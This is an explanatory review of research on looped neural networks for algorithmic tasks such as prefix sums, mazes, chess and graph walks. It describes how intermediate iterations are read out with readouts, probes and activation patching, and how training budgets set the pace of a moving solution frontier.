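# Readable intermediate iterations in looped networks trained on algorithmic tasks

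## What are these networks, and how is an iteration made visible?

Most neural networks pass an input through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A looped network instead applies one block of layers repeatedly with the same weights, and the output of each pass becomes the input of the next. Each pass is called an iteration. The block always produces a state of the same shape, so a researcher can stop after any iteration, send the state through the layers that normally produce the final answer, and look at the result.

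On small problems with a known solution method, such as running sums, mazes or long addition, these early answers often look like unfinished work. For example, the start of a string is correct but the rest is still wrong, or a path extends only partway through a maze. The network may have learned an algorithm, with each early answer showing a later step, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish this. The question matters beyond toy problems because some large language models now loop as well, and they do part of their reasoning in internal states that nobody can read as text.

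### Early versions

Most of the parts existed by 2018. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) described a network that writes the whole input into a grid of numbers, then applies the same convolutional unit to the grid once for every input symbol. They trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, and the best network from 729 training runs added and multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without an error. They also released a video of the grid after each step. The video showed raw internal values rather than decoded answers, but they could still see that the network moved part of its contents down at every step when duplicating a sequence.

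*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) let a network take several internal steps before giving its final answer. The same output weights produced an answer at each step, an extra "halting" unit determined how many steps to take, and the final answer was a weighted average of the intermediate ones. One of the test problems, deciding whether a 64-element vector contains an odd number of ones, is an earlier form of the prefix-sum task below.

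*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied both ideas to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. In a transformer, each position in a sequence gathers information from other positions through attention. The 2018 model repeated one shared block and could halt separately at each position. On question answering, its attention was nearly uniform at first and became concentrated on the relevant facts in later steps. Later variants often dropped the halting mechanism, according to the review of earlier work in *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026).

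### The deep thinking network

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, set up the experiment that most later work on readable iterations builds on. Their convolutional design, which soon acquired the name deep thinking network, has no halting unit. The experimenter chooses the number of iterations m, and the network computes

f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x)))

Here x is the problem. The encoder p is a single convolutional layer that turns x into features, a list of numbers for each input position. The repeated block r has four convolutional layers with skip connections, which add earlier values back in. We write rᵐ for m applications of r in a row. The output head h has three more convolutional layers and outputs two numbers per position, one for each possible label, such as "on the path" and "off the path". The state after t iterations is φₜ = rᵗ(p(x)).

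A convolution applies the same small filter at every position, so the network accepts inputs of any size and returns an output of the same size. The filter's size also limits how far information can move. Each filter in the 2021 prefix-sum model spans three neighbouring positions, so a layer can move information by at most one position. After the first iteration, the answer at a given bit can depend only on input bits up to eight places away (one for the encoder, four for the block and three for the head). Each further iteration adds four places, so some gradual spreading is built into the architecture before any learning.

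Effective depth is the number of layers applied in one forward pass, counting repeats. The prefix-sum model with 10 iterations has one encoder layer, ten passes through a four-layer block and three layers in the head, which gives 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 layers. The natural comparison is an untied model, which has the same depth but separate weights for each layer. At 44 layers, the untied model has ten different residual blocks instead of one block used ten times. Running the looped network for 20 iterations makes it 84 layers deep with no new weights, while the untied model stays at 44 layers.

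Sharing weights in this way reduces performance very little on ordinary problems. In image classification, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* that a looped network with an effective depth of 15 and 12 million weights performed almost exactly as well as an untied network with 31 million.

Training compares the output after the last iteration with the complete correct answer and averages the error over all positions. The 2021 networks received no other training signal, so their training included no partial solutions such as a half-solved maze or a partly summed string.

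### Recall and progressive loss

The first deep thinking networks often lost correct answers when they ran for too long, a failure called overthinking. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) introduced two changes to prevent this, and both affect how to read the iterations.

The first is recall. In the 2021 design the problem enters once, through the encoder, and anything the state later loses is gone. With recall the original problem goes back into the block at every iteration:

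φₜ = r([φₜ₋₁, x]), starting from φ₀ = p(x)

The brackets mean that the network stacks the problem x on top of the current features. An extra convolutional layer then reduces the stack to the shape of the state, so the block now has five layers, and 2,000 iterations on a large maze come to 10,004 layers (5 × 2,000, plus four in the encoder and head). Training leaves the block imperfect, and small distortions pile up over thousands of passes. The fresh copy of the problem is meant to let the block repair them.

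Labovich (2026) later gave a theoretical reason in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proving that under mild assumptions, and for almost all choices of weights, a looped network without recall has only a countable set of isolated fixed points (states that another iteration leaves unchanged). If such a network settles, the problem can affect only which of these predetermined points it reaches.

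The second change is the progressive loss. Ordinary training always grades the answer after exactly m iterations, the training budget. A block can then learn a routine that works only on that schedule, for instance by doing something special on iteration five. Identical weights do not rule this out, since the state itself can carry a count. For each batch of problems, Bansal and colleagues' procedure runs as follows:

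1. Draw a random number n between 0 and m − 1, and a random number k between 1 and m − n.
2. Run n iterations from the beginning without recording gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust weights.
3. Treat the resulting state as a new starting point, run k more iterations, and compare the output with the full solution. The error is the progressive loss.
4. Separately, run all m iterations from scratch and compute the ordinary loss.
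5. Adjust the weights to reduce (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × progressive loss, where α is a number between 0 and 1.

With m = 30, one batch might use n = 12 and k = 7. Because n is random, training may begin from a fresh state or from one that already contains much of the work, including errors, and the block must improve either. Because k is also random, the output may be graded after the very next iteration, so postponing the work to a known last iteration does not help. Dropping the gradients from the first n passes also prevents training from tuning those passes to prepare a convenient state for the later ones, which must work from whatever state they receive.

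These training measures discourage the network from counting iterations but don't prevent it. How strongly they discourage it also varies a lot between tasks, since the best models used α = 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and only 0.01 for mazes. Bansal and colleagues tested the random starting point separately by fixing n at 0, and accuracy on 512-bit prefix sums fell from 97% to 90%.

The progressive loss also directly rewards early outputs that are partly right. In ordinary training, the output head receives only the state after iteration m, whereas under the progressive loss it receives states from anywhere between iteration 1 and iteration m. Because the error is averaged over positions, an output with more correct positions scores better. The 2021 networks were trained without this reward for early outputs, so their readable iterations are more surprising.

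### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of transformer layers several times. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, write L × T for a block of L layers with T iterations, and they define the looped model and its untied counterpart side by side:

looped: xₜ = F(xₜ₋₁ + τₜ), for t = 1, …, T

untied: zₗ = gₗ(zₗ₋₁), for l = 1, …, L × T

F is the shared block, and each gₗ is a separate layer. Both models have effective depth L × T, but a 4 × 8 looped model has 3.2 million weights, while the untied 32-layer model has 25.7 million. Comparing them tests whether looping itself matters. If the untied model solved the task in the same gradual way, the gradual readouts would provide little evidence about weight sharing.

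The term τₜ is a learned vector that differs from one iteration to the next, so this model receives the iteration number directly, which the progressive loss is meant to withhold. It also has no recall. The looped transformers that McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained on addition in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* are closer to the deep thinking design. They use recall, under the name input injection, but add the embedded problem to the state, whereas Bansal and colleagues stack the two. Their progressive loss is also simpler, combining a full-length run with a run of random shorter length, both from the beginning. These looped transformers differ enough that a finding about one need not carry over to another.

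### The tasks

In the prefix-sum task, the input is a string of bits, and each output bit is the sum, modulo two, of the input bits up to and including that position. For example, the input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives the output 1, 1, 0, 1. A simple loop from left to right solves the task. The 2021 networks were trained on 32-bit strings and tested on strings of 40 and 44 bits. The 2022 tests used strings of up to 512 bits.

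The maze task uses images with black walls, white corridors and coloured squares for the two endpoints. The network must mark every pixel on the shortest route, and one wrong pixel makes the whole answer wrong. Schwarzschild (2023) explains in *Deep Thinking Systems* that the generator builds each maze as a spanning tree, a set of connected corridors without loops, so exactly one route joins the endpoints. Training mazes measure 9 × 9, and test mazes start at 13 × 13.

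The chess puzzles come from Lichess, an online chess server. Each is a position from the middle of a game with a single best next move, encoded as twelve 8 × 8 grids, one for each combination of piece type and colour. The network marks the square the piece moves from and the square it moves to. Because the board size is fixed, difficulty is measured by a rating based on how human players did on the puzzle. The 2021 networks trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and were tested on harder ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that this rating may be a poor measure of how much computation a puzzle needs.

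For addition, a transformer reads two numbers as text, least significant digit first, and writes the sum in the same order. McLeish and colleagues trained transformers on numbers of up to 20 digits and tested them on numbers of 100 digits and more.

Intermediate steps are easiest to check in the graph walks. Sesodia and colleagues list the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, name a starting node, and ask which node lies H hops ahead. Every intermediate node is known in advance, so a researcher knows exactly what a step-by-step solution should contain at each stage.

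Most of this work uses an easy-to-hard design, in which networks are trained on small instances with a fixed number of iterations, then tested on larger ones with more iterations allowed. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues published the prefix-sum, maze and chess datasets for this purpose in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021). A network that has memorized a mapping for small inputs should fail on large ones, and an untied network cannot add depth after training. Success on larger instances is decent evidence that the block does something reusable, but it doesn't show what the block does. Sesodia and colleagues' graph-walk models are an exception. They are trained and tested on the same range of hops with the same number of iterations, so the evidence for an algorithm has to come from their internal states.

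### Reading a state

A researcher can draw an iteration by stopping the loop after t passes and computing the readout h(φₜ), which is the output the network would have given had it ended there. This requires no further training. The researcher then converts the two output numbers at each position into a probability and draws it as a shade of grey. Each iteration becomes one column for a bit string or one image for a maze. Schwarzschild and colleagues made such a chart for a 40-bit string over 11 iterations, using a model trained on no more than 32 bits and 10 iterations.

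The usual training objective scores only the final answer. As Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, such a loss does not require any particular sequence of intermediate steps, so it is a finding that the readouts make sense at all.

In language models, the same technique is called the logit lens, after a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It takes the state after an earlier layer and applies the model's final normalization and its unembedding matrix, which converts a state into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that this amounts to assuming the remaining layers contribute nothing. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), adds that earlier layers may store information in a different format from the one the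 output layer uses, in which case the lens gives a misleading picture or none.

Looping should reduce this second problem. The states after iterations 3 and 8 both come from the same block, so they are more likely to share a format than the states after layers 12 and 32 of an untied model. But this isn't guaranteed, and in Sesodia and colleagues' experiments the readout followed every hop of the walk in only one trained model for each iteration budget.

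So an uninformative readout does not prove that the information is missing. Researchers can test for it directly with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on states from many problems to predict a chosen quantity, such as the third node of the walk. Sesodia and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each layer and hop on 4,000 prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. They subtracted the accuracy of a control probe fitted to shuffled labels from the probe's accuracy, and counted a node as decodable when the difference was at least 0.5.

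A probe and the output head can give different results for the same state. In the graph-walk model that Sesodia and colleagues examined most closely, the output head never gave more than 10% probability to a node the walk had already passed, but a probe could find such a node for about two more iterations. The state held a trace of the route, although the output head showed only the current position. However, a probe is a separately trained classifier, and it may pick up information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

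Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its intermediate states. In its general form, the experimenter replaces an internal activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input, then measures how the output changes (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026). For the graph walks, Sesodia and colleagues ran a second prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node, copied its state at the answer position into the original run after a chosen iteration, and let the remaining iterations finish. When they copied the state late enough, the model completed the second prompt's walk and gave that prompt's answer, so later iterations evidently depend on the state at that point. Because the patch replaces everything at the answer position at once, it does not isolate the particular feature that a probe has found there.

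Recall makes this test harder to interpret, because the network receives the original problem again at every iteration, which can undo the patch. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the state of one maze with that of another after 50 iterations, networks with recall went back to solving the first maze. If a patch leaves such a network's final answer unchanged, that is only weak evidence that the state played no part.

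## What happens at each iteration on prefix sums?

The string 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 has the prefix sums 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. To find them by hand, keep a running total that starts at 0 and move from left to right. Flip the total at every 1 and leave it alone at every 0:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

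Each answer follows from the previous answer and one new bit, so six short steps produce all six answers. But each answer also depends on every input bit up to that point. If the first bit were 0, all six answers would flip. On random strings, accuracy at a position therefore has to be at chance if the network hasn't taken in all the bits that determine its answer. This makes the task convenient for reading iterations.

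### The sweep across 40 bits

In Schwarzschild and colleagues' chart of a 40-bit string over 11 iterations, the early bits settle first. The boundary between solved and unsolved positions then moves along the string, and the last bits settle only in the final iteration. The researchers call this example representative and compare it to the simple left-to-right method above.

The networks need extra iterations to do well on longer strings. When looped networks ran for only as many iterations as in training, they got most 40-bit strings wrong and were only slightly better than untied models of the same depth:

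| Effective depth | Iterations | Looped | Untied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 layers | 9 | 25.0% | 22.2% |
| 44 layers | 10 | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| 48 layers | 11 | 35.2% | 22.8% |

With more iterations at test time, the looped networks solved over 90% of the longer strings. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried much deeper untied models, with 132, 264 and 528 layers. These all learned the 32-bit strings well, but their highest accuracy was only 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings, and the deepest model was not the most accurate at either length.

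Two choices by Schwarzschild and colleagues helped the looped networks somewhat. For each string, they used the output from the iteration at which the network was most confident, so the answer did not have to stay correct in later iterations. Training was unstable, and they also kept only networks that reached 100% accuracy on the training strings.

### How much of the sweep do the convolutions force?

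Each iteration in this design moves information by at most four positions. With the encoder and output head included, the reach after t iterations is 4t + 4 positions. Bit 40 is 39 positions from bit 1, and 4t + 4 first reaches 39 at t = 9. Before iteration 9, bit 40 must be a guess. The same calculation gives a limit for every iteration:

| Iterations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
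| Last position that can be better than a guess | 9 | 17 | 25 | 33 | 41 |

So no network of this design could settle the last bits early, regardless of its training. The charted network took 11 iterations, close to the minimum of nine. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained networks on 44-bit strings with 10 iterations, the minimum for that length. Those networks solved every 16-bit test string after four iterations, one more than the minimum.

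The limit gives the earliest iteration at which a bit can be right, but it doesn't explain why the early bits settle early. A network trained only on its final output could have gathered information for nine iterations and produced meaningless readouts until the tenth. The limit also doesn't explain why the looped networks succeeded on longer strings. An untied model with 68 layers has the same reach as a looped network after 16 iterations, but it failed on the strings that the looped networks solved.

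The left-to-right order in which bits are solved is only limited evidence that the network uses a left-to-right algorithm. Convolutions carry information equally well in both directions, and the order comes from the task, since bits near the start depend on fewer inputs. Suppose each position added up the input bits to its left for itself, reaching four places further at every iteration, rather than receiving a running total. Bit 5 would still finish before bit 25, and bit 25 before bit 39. A chart of solved bits would look the same for both methods, so it is consistent with the left-to-right algorithm but doesn't rule out the other.

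Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried dilated filters, which skip positions to cover a longer stretch with the same number of weights. With these filters, networks learned N-bit training strings using fewer than N layers, which ordinary width-three filters can't do. They concluded that the reach of the filters shapes the method a network learns, and left open whether another design could learn a method whose running time grows logarithmically with string length.

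### From 48 bits to 512

Bansal and colleagues tested much longer strings. They still trained on 32 bits, but with a training budget of 30 iterations. The table gives the highest average accuracy for each type of network and the iteration at which it occurred:

| Network | 48 bits | Iteration | 512 bits | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall, ordinary loss | 94.6% | 42 | 0% | – |
| No recall, progressive loss | 97.7% | 27 | 11.3% | 171 |
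| Recall, ordinary loss | 99.97% | 46 | 96.2% | 466 |
| Recall, progressive loss | 99.96% | 26 | 97.1% | 237 |
| Untied | 27.2% | – | 0% | – |

At 48 bits all the looped networks do well, but at 512 bits only those with recall do. This is probably because the frontier takes hundreds of iterations to reach the last bits of a long string, and without recall the state must preserve those bits until then. *[Re] End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* later reproduced many of Bansal and colleagues' results.

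The progressive loss hardly changes the final accuracy of the recall networks, but it cuts the number of iterations they need from 466 to 237. The locality limit can't explain this difference, because both versions have the same architecture. If the extra layer that comes with recall also spans three positions, information can travel five positions per iteration, and bit 512 could be correct as early as iteration 102. Both versions were far slower than that, so something in the training must have determined their speed.

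Bansal and colleagues also tested what a network does when its input changes after it has finished. They ran networks on a 48-bit string for 50 iterations, enough to solve it, and then flipped one input bit. Recall fed the changed string into every later iteration. Flipping bit 10, for example, reverses the correct answer at position 10 and every later position, but not at the first nine. The networks recovered, and the recovery time fell linearly with the position of the flipped bit, becoming very short near the end of the string.

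Locality explains part of this pattern, since the effect of a flipped bit has to travel to the end of the string. But a network that restarted the whole string after any change would take about equally long wherever the change was. The linear fall suggests that the networks keep the answers to the left of the change and recompute only the rest, at a steady pace. This is better evidence for a reusable procedure than the original chart, because none of the networks was trained on strings that changed midway through a run.

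### A parallel method would look different

The left-to-right method is simple but slow. In a parallel scan, all positions work at once, and each step doubles the stretch of input that a position has summed. Every position first adds the value one place to its left, then the value two places to its left, then the value four places to its left:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Positions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
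| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | first 1 |
| After adding one place back | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | first 2 |
| After adding two places back | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | first 4 |
| After adding four places back | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | all 6 |

The Hillis-Steele scan computes prefix sums over N inputs in log₂ N steps, with about N log₂ N additions, according to *SSM-RDU* (2025), a paper on hardware for sequence models. The Blelloch scan takes twice as many steps but only about 2N additions. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes the Blelloch scan as combining neighbouring pairs up a tree until the top holds the total, then passing the partial sums back down to every position. For 512 bits, the Hillis-Steele scan needs 9 steps and the Blelloch scan needs 18, while a sweep that handles one bit at a time needs 512.

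The Hillis-Steele scan and a serial sweep both finish the early positions first, so the pace at which bits settle can distinguish them, but the order cannot. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) works out the pace each method should show in a network with many layers. For a sequence of length T, the fraction of positions solved by layer l should be l/T for a step-by-step method, which grows linearly, and 2ˡ/T for a parallel scan, which doubles with every layer.

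A network with width-three convolutions could not run the scan in nine iterations, because the last step needs values from 256 places away. A transformer has no such limit, since attention can fetch information from any earlier position. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can reproduce any step-by-step process with a finite number of states in a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Running sums modulo two need just one layer, so a network could compute them without showing any gradual progress across iterations. Attention would add up the earlier bits for every position in parallel, and the rest of the layer would work out whether each count is odd.

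Liu and colleagues showed that ordinary transformers do learn such shortcuts in training, though the shortcuts often fail on lengths outside the training range. Li and colleagues looked for signs of the method inside trained models. They taught language models, mostly a small one from the Pythia family, to track the order of three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. A linear probe for the current order became more accurate roughly exponentially with depth, and activation patching gave the matching pattern. Some models first computed whether the number of swaps was even or odd, then used a scan for the rest. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of the models. But all the models had separate weights for each layer, so the study left open what a looped transformer would do.

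### A frontier without the locality limit

In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained about 170 small transformers, the largest with about 25 million weights. Most of them were looped, and the looped models use recall. The main tasks generalize prefix sums. Each input symbol stands for a rearrangement of a few objects, and the correct output at each position is the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. The task S₄ uses all 24 rearrangements of four objects, S₅ uses all 120 rearrangements of five, and A₅ uses the 60 of those that take an even number of swaps. Z₆₀ is addition modulo 60, and parity is the running sum modulo two.

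The convergence time τ(n, i) is the iteration at which the readout at position i of an n-symbol input settles. If τ(32, 16) is 16 and τ(32, 17) is 17, the settled region is growing by one position per iteration. The speed v is the number of positions that settle per iteration, so a whole input takes about n/v iterations.

In the models that learned the task, the solved positions formed one unbroken stretch from the start of the string. This stretch grew by a constant amount at each iteration, rather than doubling as it would in a parallel scan. The result is important because no convolution limits how far information can move in these models. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with learned position codes, which supply the addresses a parallel scan would need, and the stretch still grew at a constant rate.

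On A₅, with n iterations for n symbols, only 8 of 22 training runs learned to chain the rearrangements, and the rest never got past the second position. None of the standard runs learned S₅, because combining even two of its 120 rearrangements was too hard to learn alongside the chaining. When training began with a long stage on pairs alone, all 10 runs learned S₅.

Forcing the models to work serially did not help either. Zhang and colleagues revealed the input one symbol per iteration, so a model had to proceed from left to right. Models trained this way learned parity and worked on inputs four times the training length, but they failed on every rearrangement task, including A₅, which some models had learned when given the whole input at once. The frontier that emerges in free training is therefore easier to learn than an imposed one.

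Zhang and colleagues think weight sharing causes the serial frontier, but their evidence is indirect. They compared networks of effective depth 12, ranging from fully shared to fully separate weights, on sequences of 64 symbols, twice the longest training length. On S₄, the looped network got 21% of positions right, an untied network with the same total number of weights got 15%, and an untied network with the same width and about ten times as many weights got 26%. On A₅, networks with the same total number of weights failed to learn the task once they had three or more separate sets of weights. These tests show that sharing can help a small network learn, but they measured only accuracy, not how the readouts changed with depth. The claim that untied transformers use parallel scans on such tasks rests on Liu and colleagues' earlier work, and Li and colleagues' probes support it. Comparing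 readouts and probes from looped and untied models trained side by side would test the explanation more directly.

### The speed follows the training budget

The frontier's speed depends on how many iterations the network had in training. If training inputs have n symbols and the budget is T iterations, the network must cover at least n/T positions per iteration to finish in time. Zhang and colleagues call this the demand, and their law is

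v ≈ n/T

With 32 symbols, budgets of 64, 32, 16 and 8 iterations give demands of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 symbols per iteration. Across 23 models on S₄ with an eightfold range of demands, measured speed scaled as demand to the power 0.98 ± 0.04, which is close to exact proportionality. So networks trained with a larger budget are slower. The loss doesn't reward finishing early, which explains why nothing pushes the speed up, but not why networks so rarely finish early anyway.

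The table lists measured speeds from several training schedules. Under the logarithmic budget, a model gets ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3 iterations, which is 8 for 32 symbols. The required speed therefore rises with length, up to 4 positions per iteration, and the models learn an intermediate speed.

| Task and training | Budget for n symbols | Demand | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₅, from scratch | n | 1 | about 1.0 |
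| A₅, from scratch | logarithmic | up to 4 | about 2 |
| S₅, after training on pairs | n | 1 | 1.0 |
| A₅, retrained | n, then logarithmic | 1, then up to 4 | 1.0, then 2.0 |
| S₄, retrained | n, then logarithmic | 1, then up to 4 | 1.0, then 2.4 |
| S₄, retrained | logarithmic, then n | up to 4, then 1 | 2.4, then 1.2 |

The retrained models are the best evidence that the budget itself sets the speed. They started with weights that already solved the task, then continued training under a different budget, and their frontiers sped up or slowed down accordingly. Zhang and colleagues also continued training pairs of models from identical weights, one with its old budget and one with a tighter budget. In every pair, the one with the tighter budget became faster than the other.

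The speed can also be used to predict when to stop. An S₄ model on 48 symbols came close to the best possible accuracy when stopped after n/v iterations, with v measured at training lengths.

Two tasks, parity and Z₆₀, depart from the law. Parity models progressed faster than their budget required. With a budget proportional to length, each additional bit took only 0.5 to 0.7 iterations, so the frontier advanced about 1.4 to 2 bits per iteration. Running sums modulo two may be easy enough for attention that one pass through the block handles more than one bit even when the budget doesn't require it. The Z₆₀ models followed the law under loose budgets but not under tight ones. Addition modulo 60 gives the same result in any order, which may allow methods that the rearrangement tasks do not.

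The law also fits the older convolutional results surprisingly well. Bansal and colleagues' networks trained on 32 bits with 30 iterations, a demand of about 1.07 bits per iteration. At that speed, 48 bits should take 45 iterations and 512 bits should take 480. The recall networks with ordinary loss reached their best accuracy at iterations 46 and 466. The progressive loss is applied to the answer after 23 iterations on average, and often much sooner, so it requires more speed, and networks trained with it were about twice as fast. The 2021 network trained on 32 bits with 10 iterations, a demand of 3.2 bits per iteration. That predicts 12 or 13 iterations for 40 bits, and the network took 11. This is only a rough check, because the iteration with the best average accuracy is not a measured frontier. But it suggests a plausible answer to the question that the 512-bit results left open, which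 is that the training budget seems to determine a network's actual speed, up to a maximum set by the convolutions.

Wu and colleagues, who also found that an iteration can cover more than one step on graph walks, saw a similar pace in looped transformers that output only the parity of a whole string. They trained three models without recall on strings of up to 20 bits, always grading the answer for an n-bit string after exactly n iterations. On strings of 41 to 490 bits, the correct answer still appeared close to iteration n, drifting by only 0.6 to 1.3 iterations per 100 bits. Even this small drift matters because the models do not hold on to a correct answer. On strings of 101 to 500 bits, the output at exactly iteration n was correct only 35% to 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. These models have a single output, so they show no frontier, but their timing suggests that they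 too learned to advance by about one bit per iteration.

### Does the later computation depend on the frontier?

A readout could show a moving frontier even if the network's actual computation happened elsewhere. To test this, Zhang and colleagues patched activations at one position at a time and checked which answers changed. They did this for 72 combinations of position and iteration in each of two models.

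Damage never spread to the left. This is expected because most of these models have no position codes, and such a model can only tell the order of its symbols if each position attends only to earlier ones. To the right, unsolved positions picked up the error, but positions the frontier had already passed kept their answers. The boundary between these two groups moved at the same speed as the frontier in the readouts, so the readouts reflect when each position stops depending on the ones before it.

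Zhang and colleagues also patched separate parts of the block and found that attention in the first of its two layers carries almost all the damage from one position to another, while attention in the second carries very little. A single attention layer therefore seems to move the frontier forward in every iteration.

Some models store a finished answer, while others keep checking it against the input. In three of the four models that Zhang and colleagues examined, damage to a solved position was permanent 95% to 99% of the time, so these models compute an answer once and then store it. In an A₅ model the figure was only 2%, because the model restored the right value within an iteration. The same difference appeared when the researchers copied the solved part of one input's state into a run on another input. An S₄ model kept nearly all of the copied answers, while the A₅ model replaced 99%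 of them with the right answers for the new input. Both kinds of model produce a steady frontier, so the readouts alone are not enough to tell them apart. The convolutional networks with recall behave more like the A₅ model, since they correct their answers after a bit flip.

A model that finishes its sweep at training length is also more likely to be accurate on longer inputs. For each of three tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained 16 models that differed only in their random seed. They measured how much of a 32-symbol input the frontier covered within the budget, then compared this with accuracy on 64 and 128 symbols. The rank correlation was 0.83 on S₄, 0.90 on A₅ and 0.58 on parity. Measures of how similar successive states are were worse predictors, which fits their argument that knowing a network is near a fixed point tells you little about how it got there.

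### The original benchmark with attention

Zhang and colleagues finally trained looped transformers on the prefix-sum dataset from 2021, using the official 32-bit training strings. The table gives the share of strings with every bit correct:

| Model | 32 bits | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget n, best run | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Budget n, second run | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
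| Budget n, other two runs | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic budget, all runs | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the two successful runs, the frontier advanced linearly, at the same speed across lengths. This constant speed also explains why the logarithmic budget failed. At 512 bits, that budget allows 12 iterations, so the frontier would have to advance about 43 bits per iteration, but networks trained this way learn speeds of around 2 bits per iteration.

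Even the best of these transformers broke down somewhere between 128 and 256 bits, while Bansal and colleagues' convolutional networks solved 97% of the 512-bit strings. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to locality. Convolutions force a linear frontier, but they also protect each position from interference from distant bits. Attention lacks this protection and often becomes unreliable on inputs much longer than those in training.

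## What happens at each iteration on mazes?

Unlike a string of bits, a maze has no natural direction. The route can wind anywhere, and Schwarzschild notes that swapping the start and the end leaves the correct answer unchanged. So the part of the maze where a network's output settles first can reveal more about its method than the left-to-right order did on prefix sums.

### The 2021 picture

Schwarzschild and colleagues plotted a network's readout for one maze after successive iterations. They had trained the network on 9 × 9 mazes using six iterations. By iteration 4, the readout contains two candidate routes. At iteration 7, one more than in training, it matches the solution exactly. At iteration 9, a few pixels are wrong again.

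Every maze in this dataset has only one route, so at least one of the two candidates must have run into a dead end or through a wall. The network first marked too much and then removed part of it, rather than drawing a single line from start to finish. The errors at iteration 9 are a mild case of overthinking.

### From 9 × 9 to 801 × 801

An n × n maze becomes an image 2n + 6 pixels wide, because each cell takes up 2 × 2 pixels and the border adds three pixels on each side. A 9 × 9 maze has 49 open cells, a 59 × 59 maze has 1,799 and a 201 × 201 maze has 20,401. Bansal and colleagues trained all their maze networks on the smallest of these sizes, with a budget of 30 iterations. The table gives the best average accuracy of each type, with the spread between training runs for the two types that solved the larger mazes:

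| Network | 13 × 13 | 59 × 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, progressive loss | 99.9% | 97.3% ± 0.7 |
| Recall, ordinary loss | 99.9% | 82.7% ± 15.1 |
| No recall, progressive loss | 86.1% | 0% |
| No recall, ordinary loss | 85.6% | 0% |
| Untied | 38.2% | 0% |

Only networks with recall solve any large mazes. The progressive loss raises the average success rate from 83% to 97%, and the spreads suggest it does so mainly by making poor training runs rarer.

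Later studies found training less reliable. Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024), in *NeuralSolver*, repeated the 59 × 59 test with ten training runs of each recall network. Accuracy averaged 91% with the progressive loss and 87% without it, with standard deviations of 27 and 28 points. Nine nearly perfect runs and one almost complete failure would give similar figures. Bansal and colleagues had excluded runs that didn't reach 99% accuracy on their training mazes, so their averages cover only runs that trained well. This removed one in five of the recall networks. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, also report that deep thinking networks are often unstable in training.

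A network that does train well can be very reliable. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested one of Bansal and colleagues' trained networks on 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all of them.

Bansal and colleagues' network solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201. Of the 26 failures, 20 had exactly one wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven.

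The largest example is a single 801 × 801 maze with 321,601 open cells. The network almost certainly ran for 20,000 iterations on it, or 667 times the training budget. Bansal and colleagues' main text gives that figure, but the caption in their appendix gives 10,000, and Schwarzschild's dissertation repeats the caption. Both versions put the effective depth at 100,004 layers, which matches 20,000 iterations in this design, while 10,000 would give 50,004.

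### Why the iterations take so long

The reach of the filters explains much less on mazes than on prefix sums. Convolutions pass information through walls, so how soon it can reach a pixel depends on straight-line distance, not corridor length. Information can travel five pixels per iteration, so after five iterations every pixel of a 13 × 13 maze can depend on every other. But a representative network with recall and progressive loss took an average of 22 iterations to solve mazes of this size.

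The extra time makes sense if the network has to follow the corridors, which can wind through many of the 97 open cells in a 13 × 13 maze. A signal travelling along a corridor at the full speed of five pixels, or 2.5 cells, per iteration would cover about 55 cells in 22 iterations. This is only a rough calculation, but it suggests that the network works through the maze gradually.

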